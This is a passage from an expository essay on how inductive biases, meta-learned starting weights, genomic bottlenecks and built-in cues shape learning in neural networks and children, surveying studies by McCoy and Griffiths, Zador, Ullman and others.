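2. **Train the copy.** The copy trains on between 10 and 200 strings, in batches of ten. It should come to predict B after every A, and to give equal odds to another A and the end of the string after every B.
3. **Test the copy.** After each batch, the software measures the copy's errors on 1,000 strings from the same language.
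4. **Adjust the original.** The software calculates how a small change to the starting weights would have altered those errors, changes the weights in the direction that lowers them, and discards the copy.

In its basic form, the last step is

new M = M − γ ∇L(M′)

where M is the set of starting weights, M′ is the copy after training, L is the copy's error on the test strings and γ is the size of the step. The gradient ∇ is taken with respect to M. The original network is therefore never trained to produce (AB)+ itself. Its weights move towards a place from which a copy would learn (AB)+ faster, and the next episode does the same for another language.

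A toy network with a single weight shows what this achieves. Suppose three languages need the weight to be 2, 4 and 9, and a short training run covers half the distance to the right value. If the weight starts at 0, the three copies of the network, one for each language, end up 1, 2 and 4.5 away from their right values. If it starts at 5, they end up 1.5, 0.5 and 2 away, and the average squared error falls from 8.4 to 2.2. Although 5 is not the right value for any of the three languages, starting there gives the lowest average squared error after training.

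### Artificial languages and English

McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on the 56 languages that Yang and Piantadosi had used, none of which appeared in the meta-learning. They gave it between one and 10,000 strings from each language. Its scores were close to the Bayesian learner's. The same network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples to reach a given score. The Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days to learn a language, and the network took between 10 milliseconds and five minutes.

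Those figures don't include meta-learning, during which the temporary copies trained on about 2.6 million strings in total. McCoy and Griffiths use meta-learning only to build in a bias and don't claim that children get theirs this way.

They also removed building blocks from the distribution of artificial languages and repeated the meta-learning. Without repetition, the network did much worse on languages that need repetition. Without synchrony, it did worse on languages that need both repetition and synchrony. The choice of artificial languages for meta-learning therefore affected which new languages the network learned easily.

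The next test used 8.6 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children. The meta-learning had used at most ten symbols, whereas this text had a vocabulary of 17,096, so the researchers replaced the network's first and last layers with random ones before training it on English. They measured perplexity, which is

perplexity = P(W)^(−1/N)

where P(W) is the probability that the network gives to a text W of N words. A perplexity of 20 means that the network is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The network with random starting weights reached 19.75 and the one with the built-in bias 19.66, an improvement of about half a percent.

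A bias should matter more when data are scarce, and in some cases it did. According to the 2023 preprint of McCoy and Griffiths's paper, the bias lowered perplexity from 23.4 to 22.7 for the large network trained on half the text. For a much smaller network trained on one thirty-second of the text, about 270,000 words, it lowered perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2, or 11%. But a large network with very little text gained almost nothing. McCoy and Griffiths suspect that a network needs a certain amount of English to adapt a bias acquired from artificial languages, and that larger networks need more.

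They also tested networks on minimal pairs, which are pairs of similar sentences where only one is grammatical. A network passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. The built-in bias raised accuracy by less than one and a half percentage points on each of four collections of pairs. On two of them, much of the gain came from nested phrases, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue", which resemble the repetition in the artificial languages. The bias also strengthened the network's tendency to give a higher probability to a sentence it had just seen. The researchers had predicted this effect from synchrony, but it remained when they removed synchrony. The bias therefore had less predictable effects on English than on the artificial languages.

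### A strong bias without symbols

McCoy and Griffiths's network learns artificial languages quickly even though its bias is stored only as connection strengths, so the strength of a bias can vary separately from the form in which it is stored. In earlier work, strong biases usually came with symbols, as in Bayesian models. Most neural networks lacked both and needed a lot of data, which made it easy to conclude that learning grammar quickly requires a mind that stores rules.

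A nativist can therefore defend an innate bias towards grammar without having to find rules written in the brain. An empiricist who shows that the brain is a network without symbols still has to show that it starts without such a bias. The method could also help researchers compare theories, because they can give identical networks different biases and see which network learns most like a child.

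The method has also worked outside language. In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) used it to give a network a preference for concepts with short logical definitions, such as "green or triangle". In one test, people and networks were given nine labelled objects, each with four yes-or-no features, and then sorted all 16 possible objects into two categories. The answers of the network with this preference accounted for 95% of the variation in people's answers. A standard network gave all 16 objects the same probability, so it had learned nothing useful from the nine examples.

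### What the starting weights contain

It is less clear that the network acquired the particular bias its designers wrote down. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, repeated the meta-learning with 5,000 languages and varied how often the network was trained on simple and complicated ones. If the network were learning a preference for simplicity, training it more often on complicated languages should have made it worse at learning simple ones, but this made no real difference.

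They then tried meta-learning with a single language, shuffling the symbols between episodes. The language ABC, AABBCC, AAABBBCCC and so on, which requires counting, helped the network learn other languages about as much as all 5,000 did. Languages that need no counting, such as A, AA, AAA, gave little or no benefit. Meta-learning also did not help a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM that can't keep an exact count. Goodale and colleagues conclude that the method builds in useful mechanisms such as counters. They did not look for counters inside the networks, but their explanation accounts for the results better than a preference for short rules does. It also fits McCoy and Griffiths's ablations, because a network is unlikely to develop a mechanism for repetition if the languages used in meta-learning contain none.

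Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, object to the word "prior". A prior keeps its influence however long the computation runs, whereas starting weights are a single point whose influence fades with training. In the toy example, ten short runs instead of one would bring starting values of 0 and 5 to within 0.01 of the same value.

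McCoy and Griffiths stopped training on each new language after 6 to 15 passes through small samples. When Well and colleagues continued for 55 passes, the network fitted the training strings better but new strings worse, most clearly in languages with a wide variety of strings. They also criticise the original score for covering only the 25 most frequent strings. After training on 1,000 strings from the language AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on, the longest with 16 As, the network had a perfect score. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 As, while the Bayesian learner had found the rule and could handle any number of As.

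Going from 16 to 38 is still generalisation, and people also lose track of deeply nested clauses. The tenfold saving over an ordinary network still holds despite this criticism, at least for common strings, because both networks were given the same test. But the claim that the network matches the Bayesian learner does not hold. Favourable starting weights and brief training still give the network an inductive bias, but a weaker one than the prior they were meant to copy.

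### Networks trained on a child's share of text

Other researchers have trained networks on child-sized amounts of text without such preparation. Estimates of how many words a child hears by age five range from 6 million to 60 million, while most language models train on billions. In BabyLM, a series of challenges that began in 2023, researchers train models on 10 million or 100 million words. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?* argues, however, that attempts to show learning without language-specific priors have all given models much more data and easier tasks than children get.

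Yang and colleagues designed their assessment to be closer to a child's situation. They trained transformers on 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three quarters of it transcribed speech, after removing the sentences that they counted as direct evidence for the rules being tested. A further model trained on 100 million words with nothing removed. The test had 4,500 minimal pairs covering four phenomena that nativists often cite:

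- **Question formation**, the rule about auxiliaries.
- **Islands**, which are phrases that a question word cannot be moved out of. "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is fine, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not.
- **Binding**, which determines who "herself" refers to. "The boy said the girl likes herself" is fine, but "The boy said the girl likes himself" is not.
- ***Wanna***, which is possible in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

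The table shows how often the models preferred the grammatical sentence. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-2 is an older model of the same design, trained on 40 gigabytes of text. The last column gives results from earlier studies of children.

| Phenomenon | 10 million words | 50 million words | 100 million words | GPT-2 | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 56% | 54% | 52% | 79% | 80% (up to age 5) |
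| Islands | 68% | 72% | 82% | 95% | 78% to 93% (ages 4 to 5, two kinds) |
| Binding | 53% | 65% | 73% | 78% | 89% (age 6) |
| *Wanna* | 78% | 85% | 92% | 44% | no comparable figure |

The children acted out sentences or produced them, so their scores are only roughly comparable with the models'. Even so, a six-year-old who has heard at most tens of millions of words does better on binding than the model trained on 100 million. Yang and colleagues conclude that innate grammar is not the only possible source of these generalisations, because the transformers scored above chance on all four phenomena after 10 million words. They also conclude that learning as efficiently as a child requires some further bias.

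The first conclusion is weaker than it looks. The same study also tested a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four and so cannot represent a clause. Trained on the same 10 million words, it scored 61% on question formation and 77% on *wanna*, so a model can score about as well as the transformer on these two phenomena without a grammatical rule. On question formation, the classic example, the transformer did not improve with ten times as much training text. The better evidence comes from islands and binding, where the transformer clearly beat the simple model. But the result on islands depends on the test, since another group found that models trained on BabyLM text failed on two kinds of island under stricter conditions.

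The network also had indirect help from its training text. Over a fifth of the 100 million words came from short stories written by AI models that had learned their grammar from far more text than any child hears.

Putting the direct evidence back at its natural rate (about 0.2% of sentences for questions and 0.07% for binding) did not consistently help. This supports the empiricist point that learners can use indirect evidence, although it may also mean that these models are poor at learning from rare sentences.

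Yang and colleagues then added three biases to a transformer trained on 10 million words. They trained one version on strings of nested brackets before it saw any English. In another, they used the grammatical structure of each sentence to guide attention. A third concentrated on recent words at first and gradually widened its view, to imitate a child's growing memory. Guiding attention by structure worked best on general tests of grammar and also helped with questions and binding, while brackets combined with the memory limit helped with islands. No bias improved performance on all four phenomena. The structural guidance relied on software that had already analysed every sentence, so it gave the network far more than a tendency to look for structure.

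### Impossible languages

A good model of human learners should perhaps have difficulty learning some languages. Linguists describe certain rules as impossible because no human language uses them, such as a rule that places an ending a fixed number of words after the verb. Critics argue that if a language model learns such a rule as easily as English, its success with English is no evidence about how people learn.

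In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues trained models on altered versions of English designed to be impossible as human languages. Futrell and Mahowald, who worked on that study, report in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that every impossible version was harder to learn than English, disputing a critic's account that only two were. They attribute the difference to biases that suit the structure of language, including one towards patterns in which related words are close together. Such a bias could be useful for many other tasks, so the result does not show that the models have anything specific to grammar.

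It also doesn't show that the models share human limits. They learned the impossible versions less well, but a hard limit would have stopped them from learning those versions at all. People may not have hard limits either. Futrell and Mahowald point to a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. The volunteers already spoke a language, though, and may have solved the impossible version as a puzzle. For these reasons, Futrell and Mahowald treat the experiments on models as a way to find out which biases a model has, rather than as a pass-or-fail test of whether models are relevant to linguistics.

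### Do language models refute innate grammar?

Some researchers, including Piantadosi, have argued that language models refute Chomsky's view that grammar is innate, because the models learn grammar very well with no grammatical rules built in. GPT-5.4, for example, scored over 90% on every part of Yang and colleagues' test. These results refute the claim that no general learner could acquire such grammar from text. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, however, is about what a child can learn from a child's experience, which can't be tested with a model trained on a large part of the internet.

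At the other extreme, some linguists dismiss the models because they compute statistics over strings of words, whereas human grammar builds nested structures. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system trained on strings can still come to represent structure, just as children who hear only sounds learn more than sounds. In one of their examples, networks trained in 2018 to convert statements into questions learned to move the first auxiliary. A 2025 study trained networks on the same sentences to predict each next word, and they learned the rule based on structure instead. The sentences were artificial, but the comparison shows that the training objective can supply a bias that comes from neither the data nor rules written by the designers.

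Futrell and Mahowald take a position between these two. They think language models do have biases, but soft ones that make some grammars easier to learn without excluding others, like a Bayesian prior that gives every grammar some probability. They accept that people may have innate biases, including some specific to language, but they think the models are evidence against the idea that such biases must be strict and narrowly linguistic. Two of their critics, Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz, reply that every learner has strict limits, because its design determines what it can represent. That is true, but a limitation shared by every learner cannot distinguish a nativist theory from an empiricist one.

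Pretraining may also supply biases that once seemed to require symbols. The bracket experiment is a small example, in which an ordinary network became better at general tests of English grammar after practising on nested strings. But when McCoy and Griffiths combined all 25,000 artificial languages into one dataset and pretrained a network on it in the usual way, the network learned new languages much less well than one trained by meta-learning. They also consider systems such as ChatGPT unsuitable as models of a newborn, because these have already learned the languages that a child has yet to learn. Some researchers answer that pretraining should be compared with evolution instead of childhood.

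### Biases for different kinds of text

Language models use almost the same architecture for stories, computer code and mathematics, which suggests that one general set of biases is enough. In November 2026, Teney, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* with more than 6,000 small transformers. They changed only the activation functions, the curves that turn a unit's input into its output. For each kind of text, they trained a group of models whose curves could change along with their weights. They then kept two curves, described by 128 numbers in all, and trained new models from random weights with those curves fixed.

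The tuned curves improved learning on all seven datasets. Curves tuned on ordinary language also helped with code and did no harm in mathematics, but curves tuned on mathematics made models worse at language and code. Curves tuned on scrambled text worked very poorly, so the useful curves must have reflected the order of words or symbols, not just how common each was. The researchers also froze a mathematics model at its random starting weights, except for the layers that handle individual symbols. Its accuracy was 22% with standard curves and 40% with tuned ones.

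These results count against the idea that one set of biases is best for everything, and they show that a useful bias can be very compact. They offer less support for innate grammar, because the "domains" are kinds of text and the researchers measured how well models predicted that text or answered mathematics questions, without testing any rule of grammar. Teney and colleagues don't know whether the advantage would persist in much larger models. The 128 numbers came from earlier training on the same kind of data rather than from a theory of language or mathematics, just as McCoy and Griffiths's starting weights came from training on thousands of artificial languages.

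## Evolution's part: genome-sized codes and pretraining

Animals get their starting point from evolution, through a genome that is very small compared with the brain it helps to build. This small size limits what an infant can inherit. AI researchers disagree about whether any part of how current models are made plays the same role as evolution.

### A genome is too small to list a brain's connections

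In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth and spiders are born ready to hunt, which leaves little time for learning. Two closely related species of deer mouse dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and pups fostered by the other species still dig like their biological parents.

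Zador explains the advantage of innate behaviour with two imaginary species that perform equally well as adults. One starts life at 98% of adult performance, while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. More of the first species survive that month and they can reproduce sooner, so they outcompete the second. But innate behaviour cannot cover everything. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. Rat pups form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps seems to be innate, though the pups have to explore a place to map it.

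How much a genome can specify is a matter of arithmetic. The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, and each letter carries two bits:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.75 gigabytes

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. To pick out the neuron at the far end of a connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. A complete list therefore needs

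10¹⁴ × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome could hold, even if it encoded nothing else. *Lost in translation* uses a deliberately low estimate of one bit per connection, but the list is still about 17,000 times too long. The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has only 302 neurons. A table recording whether each possible pair is connected needs about 91,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million.

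Human genes must therefore supply rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Zador calls the limit on what the genome can specify a genomic bottleneck and suspects that it is useful, because a short rule is more likely to work in many situations. He points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, so evolution could have given us a bigger one. But selection can also produce narrow solutions. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, contrasts a nervous system that recognises the exact outline of a rattlesnake with one that recognises snakes in general.

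The genome's size limits how long inherited rules can be, but not what they can be about. The genome is too small to hold a list of the brain's connections, and Spelke does not propose that it does, but it has room for a short rule about objects. The principle that objects are solid and persist fits in a sentence. A rule for growing a circuit that picks objects out of the signals from the eyes would be much longer, though nobody knows how long.

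### Growing a large network from a small one

Five years later, Zador and three colleagues tested whether a small code can produce a network that works before it has learned anything. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), they used a large network to perform a task and a much smaller one to represent the genome.

Every neuron in the large network has a label, typically of ten binary digits. The labels loosely imitate the molecules on the surface of real neurons that help them connect to the right partners. For each connection, the software feeds the labels of the two neurons into the small network, which outputs the connection's weight. The small network has far too few weights of its own to memorise every connection's weight, so it has to find patterns that link labels to weights.

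For handwritten digits, the large network had 784 inputs (one for each pixel), 800 units in the middle and ten outputs, with 636,010 adjustable numbers in all. Training went round this loop 500 times:

1. **Learn the task.** The large network trains briefly, on 10,000 labelled images.
2. **Update the genome.** The small network trains to reproduce the large network's new weights from the labels. (In practice, each layer has its own small network.)
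3. **Grow a new network.** The small network generates a complete set of weights, which replaces the old one. Anything it failed to capture disappears.

The large network gradually settles on a solution that works and that a short code can describe. Shuvaev and colleagues write the goal as lowering

J = E₀ + γH

where E₀ is the large network's error before any training, H is the size of the genome and γ sets how much size matters. In practice they chose a size and made the error as small as they could. The table shows how often the networks were right about new images before any learning. Guessing would give 10%.

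| Task | Numbers in the genome | Compression | Before learning | Ordinary network after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,973 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,353 | 470 times | 91% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 613 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 14,958 | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

The method also worked with reinforcement learning. In the Atari game BeamRider, a network with about 3.3 million weights played almost as well from its first episodes as a fully trained network, even though its weights had been compressed about 3,500-fold.

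This is still far from the 600,000-fold compression that a human brain would need. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that the smallest possible genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks should allow much greater compression, but they did not test a network close to the size of a brain. Their small networks were also given the row and column of each pixel in the digit images, so the layout of the image was available from the start. For the photographs, the large network was convolutional. The genome in these experiments therefore held only part of what was innate.

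### A head start, but no faster learning

An animal might inherit an ability, or it might inherit a talent for learning it quickly. Shuvaev and colleagues expected to find both, but on the photographs they found only the first. The compressed network started at a high level, then improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had already reached that level.

A control experiment on the digits complicates this. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, the network began at chance but learned markedly faster than usual. Shuffling destroys the wiring pattern and keeps only the mixture of large and small weights, so a good mixture alone can speed up learning.

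They also hoped that compression would keep what was general and discard what was specific to one task. This failed for a genome evolved on digits, which produced a network that learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights, as if it had to unlearn the digits first. A genome evolved on photographs did better. When it produced the starting weights for reading house numbers, training took about one pass through the data instead of 20. Copying all the trained weights directly shortened training by the same amount, but the genome used 92 times fewer numbers. When the researchers generated only the first layer this way, the network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy of that layer. Generating only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. Early layers detect simple features that many images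 share, while the last layers deal with the particular categories.

In one experiment, a simulated cheetah earned reward for running forward. Ordinary networks often learned odd ways of moving it, such as tumbling on its head or sliding on its back. Compressed networks learned to run normally, and when the researchers increased gravity by half, they adapted much faster than direct copies of the ordinary networks. The compression was only about fivefold, so a fairly loose bottleneck was enough to exclude the odd movements.

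These experiments only partly support Zador's hope. A bottleneck can favour general solutions, but 613 numbers were also enough to hold a good deal of knowledge about the shapes of the ten digits. A small genome is therefore no argument against innate knowledge of particular things, and nativists can cite the digits as an example.

Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their loop is unrealistic in one important way, because what the large network learns in each round goes back into the genome. This is Lamarckian inheritance, named after the biologist who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. A mouse that learns its way around a field does not pass that knowledge to its offspring through its genes.

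### Is pretraining a kind of evolution?

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, thinks pretraining is the nearest practical substitute for evolution, and calls it "crappy evolution". In an October 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, an ability that must be built in. Nobody knows how to rerun evolution, he said, but developers can give a network a lot of knowledge and ability to build on by training it to predict text from the internet.

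In a post from the same month, which MarketNews reproduced, Karpathy presents pretraining as one solution to the "cold start problem". Reinforcement learning on a hard task fails when it starts from random weights, because a network that acts at random rarely earns a reward. Karpathy had encountered this problem at OpenAI, where he tried to train agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse years before language models could serve as a starting point.

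Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, rejects the comparison between evolution and pretraining. In his view, evolution is much more like a search over architectures and reward functions, while pretraining sets the weights directly. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he compares the genome to the code that builds and trains a network, and evolution to the engineers who write that code. Learning within a lifetime then corresponds to training, and an adult's thoughts and actions to those of the trained network.

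Byrnes is right about what passes from one stage to the next. Genes influence connections only through the growth of the brain, whereas a pretrained network hands over every weight. Patel went further and suggested that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, and not the knowledge itself. This is too strong. Deer mice inherit a particular style of burrow, and Wood's chicks expected hidden objects to stay put despite thousands of events to the contrary. The digits experiment also shows that rules for wiring can carry knowledge of a particular task. (Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn and parts that do not, and would not call an inherited reflex "knowledge".)

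Karpathy replied to Patel that pretraining also does two things. The network picks up facts, and it develops general procedures, such as continuing a new pattern after seeing a few examples of it. He thinks the facts may even hold networks back, and would like to remove them and keep a "cognitive core" of those procedures. Compression is an obvious way to try this, but it might not be enough, since the smallest genome in the digits experiment still held facts about digits.

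The amounts of information are also very different. Patel's example was the version of Meta's language model Llama 3 that has 70 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they hold

70 × 10⁹ × 16 bits = 1.12 × 10¹² bits

or about 190 times the limit for the human genome. (Patel put the genome at three gigabytes, which is what it takes to store each letter as a character of text. Two bits per letter need only a quarter of that.) Pretraining has a bottleneck of its own, since the network saw 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its weights have room for only about 0.07 bits per token. Karpathy calls what it retains a "hazy recollection". But the weights are already a working network, whereas a genome has to grow into one.

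Evolution and pretraining differ most in whose experience they draw on. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope points out that animals learn throughout their lives, but almost everything they learn is lost when they die. Selection acts on which animals left descendants. Pretraining uses text in which people recorded what they learned, so the network gains the kind of knowledge that genes do not transmit. That makes pretraining more like culture than like evolution. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope estimates that culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution even if it preserved only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned.

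The comparison is therefore loose on all three points. Like evolution, pretraining provides a starting point from which further learning can succeed. But it is a poor model of what an infant starts with, because it supplies too much, and most of what it supplies is of the wrong kind.

The comparison also affects how to count a network's data. Zador suggests that the usual training of networks on labelled examples could equally be called "supervised evolution", because it has to do the work of both evolution and individual learning. If so, it is unfair to compare a network's training data with a child's experience alone, because the child also benefits from hundreds of millions of years of evolution. This is a reasonable defence of networks that need a lot of data, but the genome limits it. However long evolution has run, a child's DNA can carry at most 0.75 gigabytes of the result, so evolution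 can account for children's fast learning only if those bits are extremely well chosen.

### Searching for a starting state

Researchers can also imitate evolution more literally, by running an outer search over starting states and letting each candidate learn. Midler and Vazquez (2026) did this in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. Each network began with its parent's starting weights plus small random changes, and then trained for a while. The three networks that performed best after training became the parents of the next generation. Inheritance was not Lamarckian, because parents passed on their starting weights and nothing they had learned.

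In one task, networks learned facts about living things, such as that a canary can fly. After 4,000 generations, the evolved weights started out no better at the task than random ones. But a network that began with the evolved weights learned the task in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for one that had not evolved. Shuvaev and colleagues had found the reverse, a better start but no faster learning. The difference makes sense because Shuvaev and colleagues' loop kept weights that already worked, while Midler and Vazquez selected networks by how well they did after training.

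The experiment has serious weaknesses. One reviewer of *Evolution imposes an inductive bias* objected that each child inherits a full set of weights, which is implausible for a genome. The same reviewer asked for a comparison with networks that go through short bursts of training and random changes without selection, since it is unclear how much selection contributed to the results. Another reviewer pointed to earlier methods that do nearly the same thing. The networks also evolved on the same task they later learned, whereas animals face many tasks.

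The search also required a lot of training. If the population stayed at 100 networks, with 100 training passes each, 4,000 generations took 40 million passes. Each later learner needed about 1,450 fewer passes, so the search would reduce the total only after roughly 28,000 learners. A species can easily reach that number, but someone who wants to train a single network is better off without the search.

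In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (March 2026), Dupoux, LeCun (who debated Marcus) and Malik propose an outer search on a far larger scale. They observe that no animal starts from a randomly wired brain. They want to build a learner with three parts. Part A learns by observing, part B learns by acting, and a controller, M, decides which of them should learn, when, and from what.

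It is hard to know how such a learner could begin. A needs the informative experiences that B's actions bring, B needs A's picture of the world in order to act sensibly, and M needs reliable signals from both. Dupoux and colleagues would therefore let an outer search find a starting state for all three together. An artificial genome φ sets the initial states A₀ and B₀ and the controller M. During its simulated life, the learner updates A and B while M stays fixed:

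(Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁) = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, environment)

At the end of the learner's life, a measure L scores how well it did throughout, and the search changes φ to improve the score. People would write only the environments and the measure of success. This would apply Sutton's bitter lesson to innate structure, since the search would discover even what the learner starts with. At present, as Dupoux and colleagues note, human researchers do this work by trying out designs, publishing the results and building on one another's successes.

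The outer search is difficult because an entire life gives it only one data point. Dupoux and colleagues expect it to need millions of simulated lives, each with millions of data points, for a total of at least 10¹². If each life covers one year of experience, a million lives take a million years, or a thousand years in a simulator that runs a thousand times faster than real time. Spread over 10,000 machines, that is about five weeks. The simulator would also have to be realistic and varied, and ideally contain other agents to learn from, all of which would make it slower.

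Byrnes doubts that a search of this kind is the right tool for finding learning algorithms. He argues that automated search works best for programs that are quick to run but too complicated for anyone to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. A single trial of a learning algorithm, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and the principles are simple enough for people to work out. He expects people to design the algorithms and outer searches to adjust their settings. The proposal from Dupoux and colleagues is closer to this than it sounds, because they have already chosen the three parts and their roles by hand.

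A search can save computation by calculating which change to the starting state would have helped, instead of trying random changes and keeping the best. McCoy and Griffiths used this approach with their artificial languages, but Dupoux and colleagues warn that such methods run into severe problems with much larger systems. They suggest starting with simple, predictable environments and gradually making them more varied, so that the three parts can develop together. They still think machines able to learn this independently across many areas are "probably decades away".

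## Built-in drives and teaching signals

A designer can influence what a system learns from experience without building in any knowledge, by fixing what the system attends to or is rewarded for. Evolution may have done something similar by giving newly hatched chicks a preference for rising shapes.

### A built-in cue for finding hands

Infants learn early to recognise hands, although hands change shape constantly and seldom stand out from their surroundings. Standard computer vision programs of the early 2010s did not pick this up by themselves, even from a lot of video. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, tested whether one simple built-in cue would make the difference. (The first of them is Shimon Ullman, not the Tomer Ullman who applied the game-engine hypothesis to infants.)

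They call the cue a mover event. It occurs when a moving part of the image touches a stationary part and makes it move or change. A hand that picks up a cup causes one, while a person who walks past the table does not. The software divides the picture into squares of 30 by 30 pixels and reports a mover event when a square goes through four stages:

1. It looks the same for at least two seconds.
2. Movement flows into it and, within a second, out again.
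3. It stays still for at least two more seconds.
4. It now looks different from before.

The software doesn't need to recognise a hand or even find the outline of an object to do any of this. Infants are sensitive to one thing setting another in motion, but Ullman and colleagues leave open whether infants are born with this sensitivity or learn it early.

After each mover event, the program cuts out a larger patch around the square and follows it for two seconds. It then trains an ordinary classifier, using these patches as examples of a single category and nearby patches as counterexamples. Nobody specifies what the category is. The table shows how many of the 2,500 patches chosen by each cue contained a hand.

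| Cue | Patches with a hand |
|---|---|
| Mover events | 64.7% |
| Any movement | 16.8% |
| Features typical of pictures of people | 1.8% |
| Conspicuous regions | 0.5% |
| Regions likely to contain an object | 0.2% |

Mover events therefore supplied about 1,600 pictures of hands, compared with about a dozen from conspicuous regions.

At first the classifier found only about 2% of the hands in the test videos, with roughly one false alarm for every 20 hands it found. It detected only hands that were gripping something, because those are the ones that cause mover events. Two further procedures helped it detect hands in other shapes. The program tracked each hand it found for up to two seconds, which gave it images of the same hand in different shapes. It also learned how hands connect to the face through the shoulders and arms, so it could find a hand of an unfamiliar shape at the end of an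 arm in a familiar position. New hand shapes helped it learn new arm positions, which in turn helped it learn more hand shapes. After three passes through the training videos, it performed nearly as well as a version trained on hands labelled by people. The study used only about 65 minutes of video.

The researchers also trained the classifier on any movement instead of mover events. When they set the detectors to find 2% of the hands, 91% of detections were right with mover events and 27% with any movement. Infants might instead learn from watching their own hands, so the researchers trained a detector on video from cameras worn near adults' heads. It was right less than 5% of the time on other people's hands handling objects.

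These comparisons show that the cue made a large difference, but the videos suited it. Actors moved objects on a table in front of a fixed camera, and little else in the scene could set anything moving. In a home, pets and swinging doors would also cause mover events. The program had other built-in components too, including a face detector and the method for relating hands to bodies.

### From moving objects to direction of gaze

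The same cue can teach a program where people are looking, because people usually look at an object just before they pick it up. At the start of each mover event, the program stores a picture of the person's face together with the direction from the face to the event. When it sees a new face, it finds the ten most similar stored faces and averages their directions, giving more weight to the closest matches.

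Ullman and colleagues trained this program on videos of seven people and tested it on an eighth, repeating this until they had tested it on all eight. Its accuracy approached that of two adults who saw only the same pictures of faces. The researchers did not report a version that learned gaze from another cue, so the evidence that mover events are needed is weaker for gaze than for hands.

Infants begin to follow other people's gaze at about three to six months, which helps them learn language. Ullman and colleagues conclude that a concept such as "hand" may be neither innate nor learned unaided. Nativists can point out that the built-in cue is specific to events in which one thing acts on another, while empiricists can reply that it contains no information about what hands or eyes look like.

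### A brain with a built-in teacher

In 2016 the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone proposed that evolution gave the brain many specific objectives (he called them cost functions), each training a different part of the cortex. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, he argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have hardly explored what training signals a learner should have. He thinks the brain could help them find those signals, and he builds on a model by Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who rejects the comparison between pretraining and evolution.

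Byrnes describes the model in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* and *Two subsystems*, two parts of an online series he revised in January 2026. The model's learning subsystem consists mainly of the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, which together make up over 90% of the human brain's volume. It learns "from scratch", meaning that at first its outputs help the animal no more than random ones would. It isn't a blank slate, though, because genes supply its learning rules, its large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each part learns.

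The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. It consists of many specific rules for specific situations, and Byrnes compares it to the part of a tax program that attaches a certain form for residents of a certain state. Some of these rules are reflexes. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects a dark, expanding shape overhead and makes them run. A mouse that had to learn this response from experience might die before learning it.

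Other rules send rewards and training signals to the learning subsystem. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, a squirrel's cortex and a person's cortex learn in much the same way, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the person's rewards social status. The steering subsystem can also change with experience, though only in limited ways. For example, one circuit in mice keeps something like a count of fights won and makes a mouse with many wins more aggressive.

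### How a fixed circuit can reward a learned concept

According to Byrnes, a fixed circuit cannot get its information from the visual cortex, because experience determines which neurons there will respond to birds. Genes therefore cannot specify a connection to those neurons in advance. He thinks this is why mammals have a second visual system in the midbrain, the superior colliculus, which detects simple patterns of shape and movement.

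That explains how a mouse flees a bird, but not how someone can feel ashamed of a blunder in front of an admired colleague, because no brainstem circuit detects colleagues or admiration. The symbol grounding problem is the general difficulty of connecting symbols to the things they stand for, and Byrnes's version concerns how innate drives connect to learned concepts.

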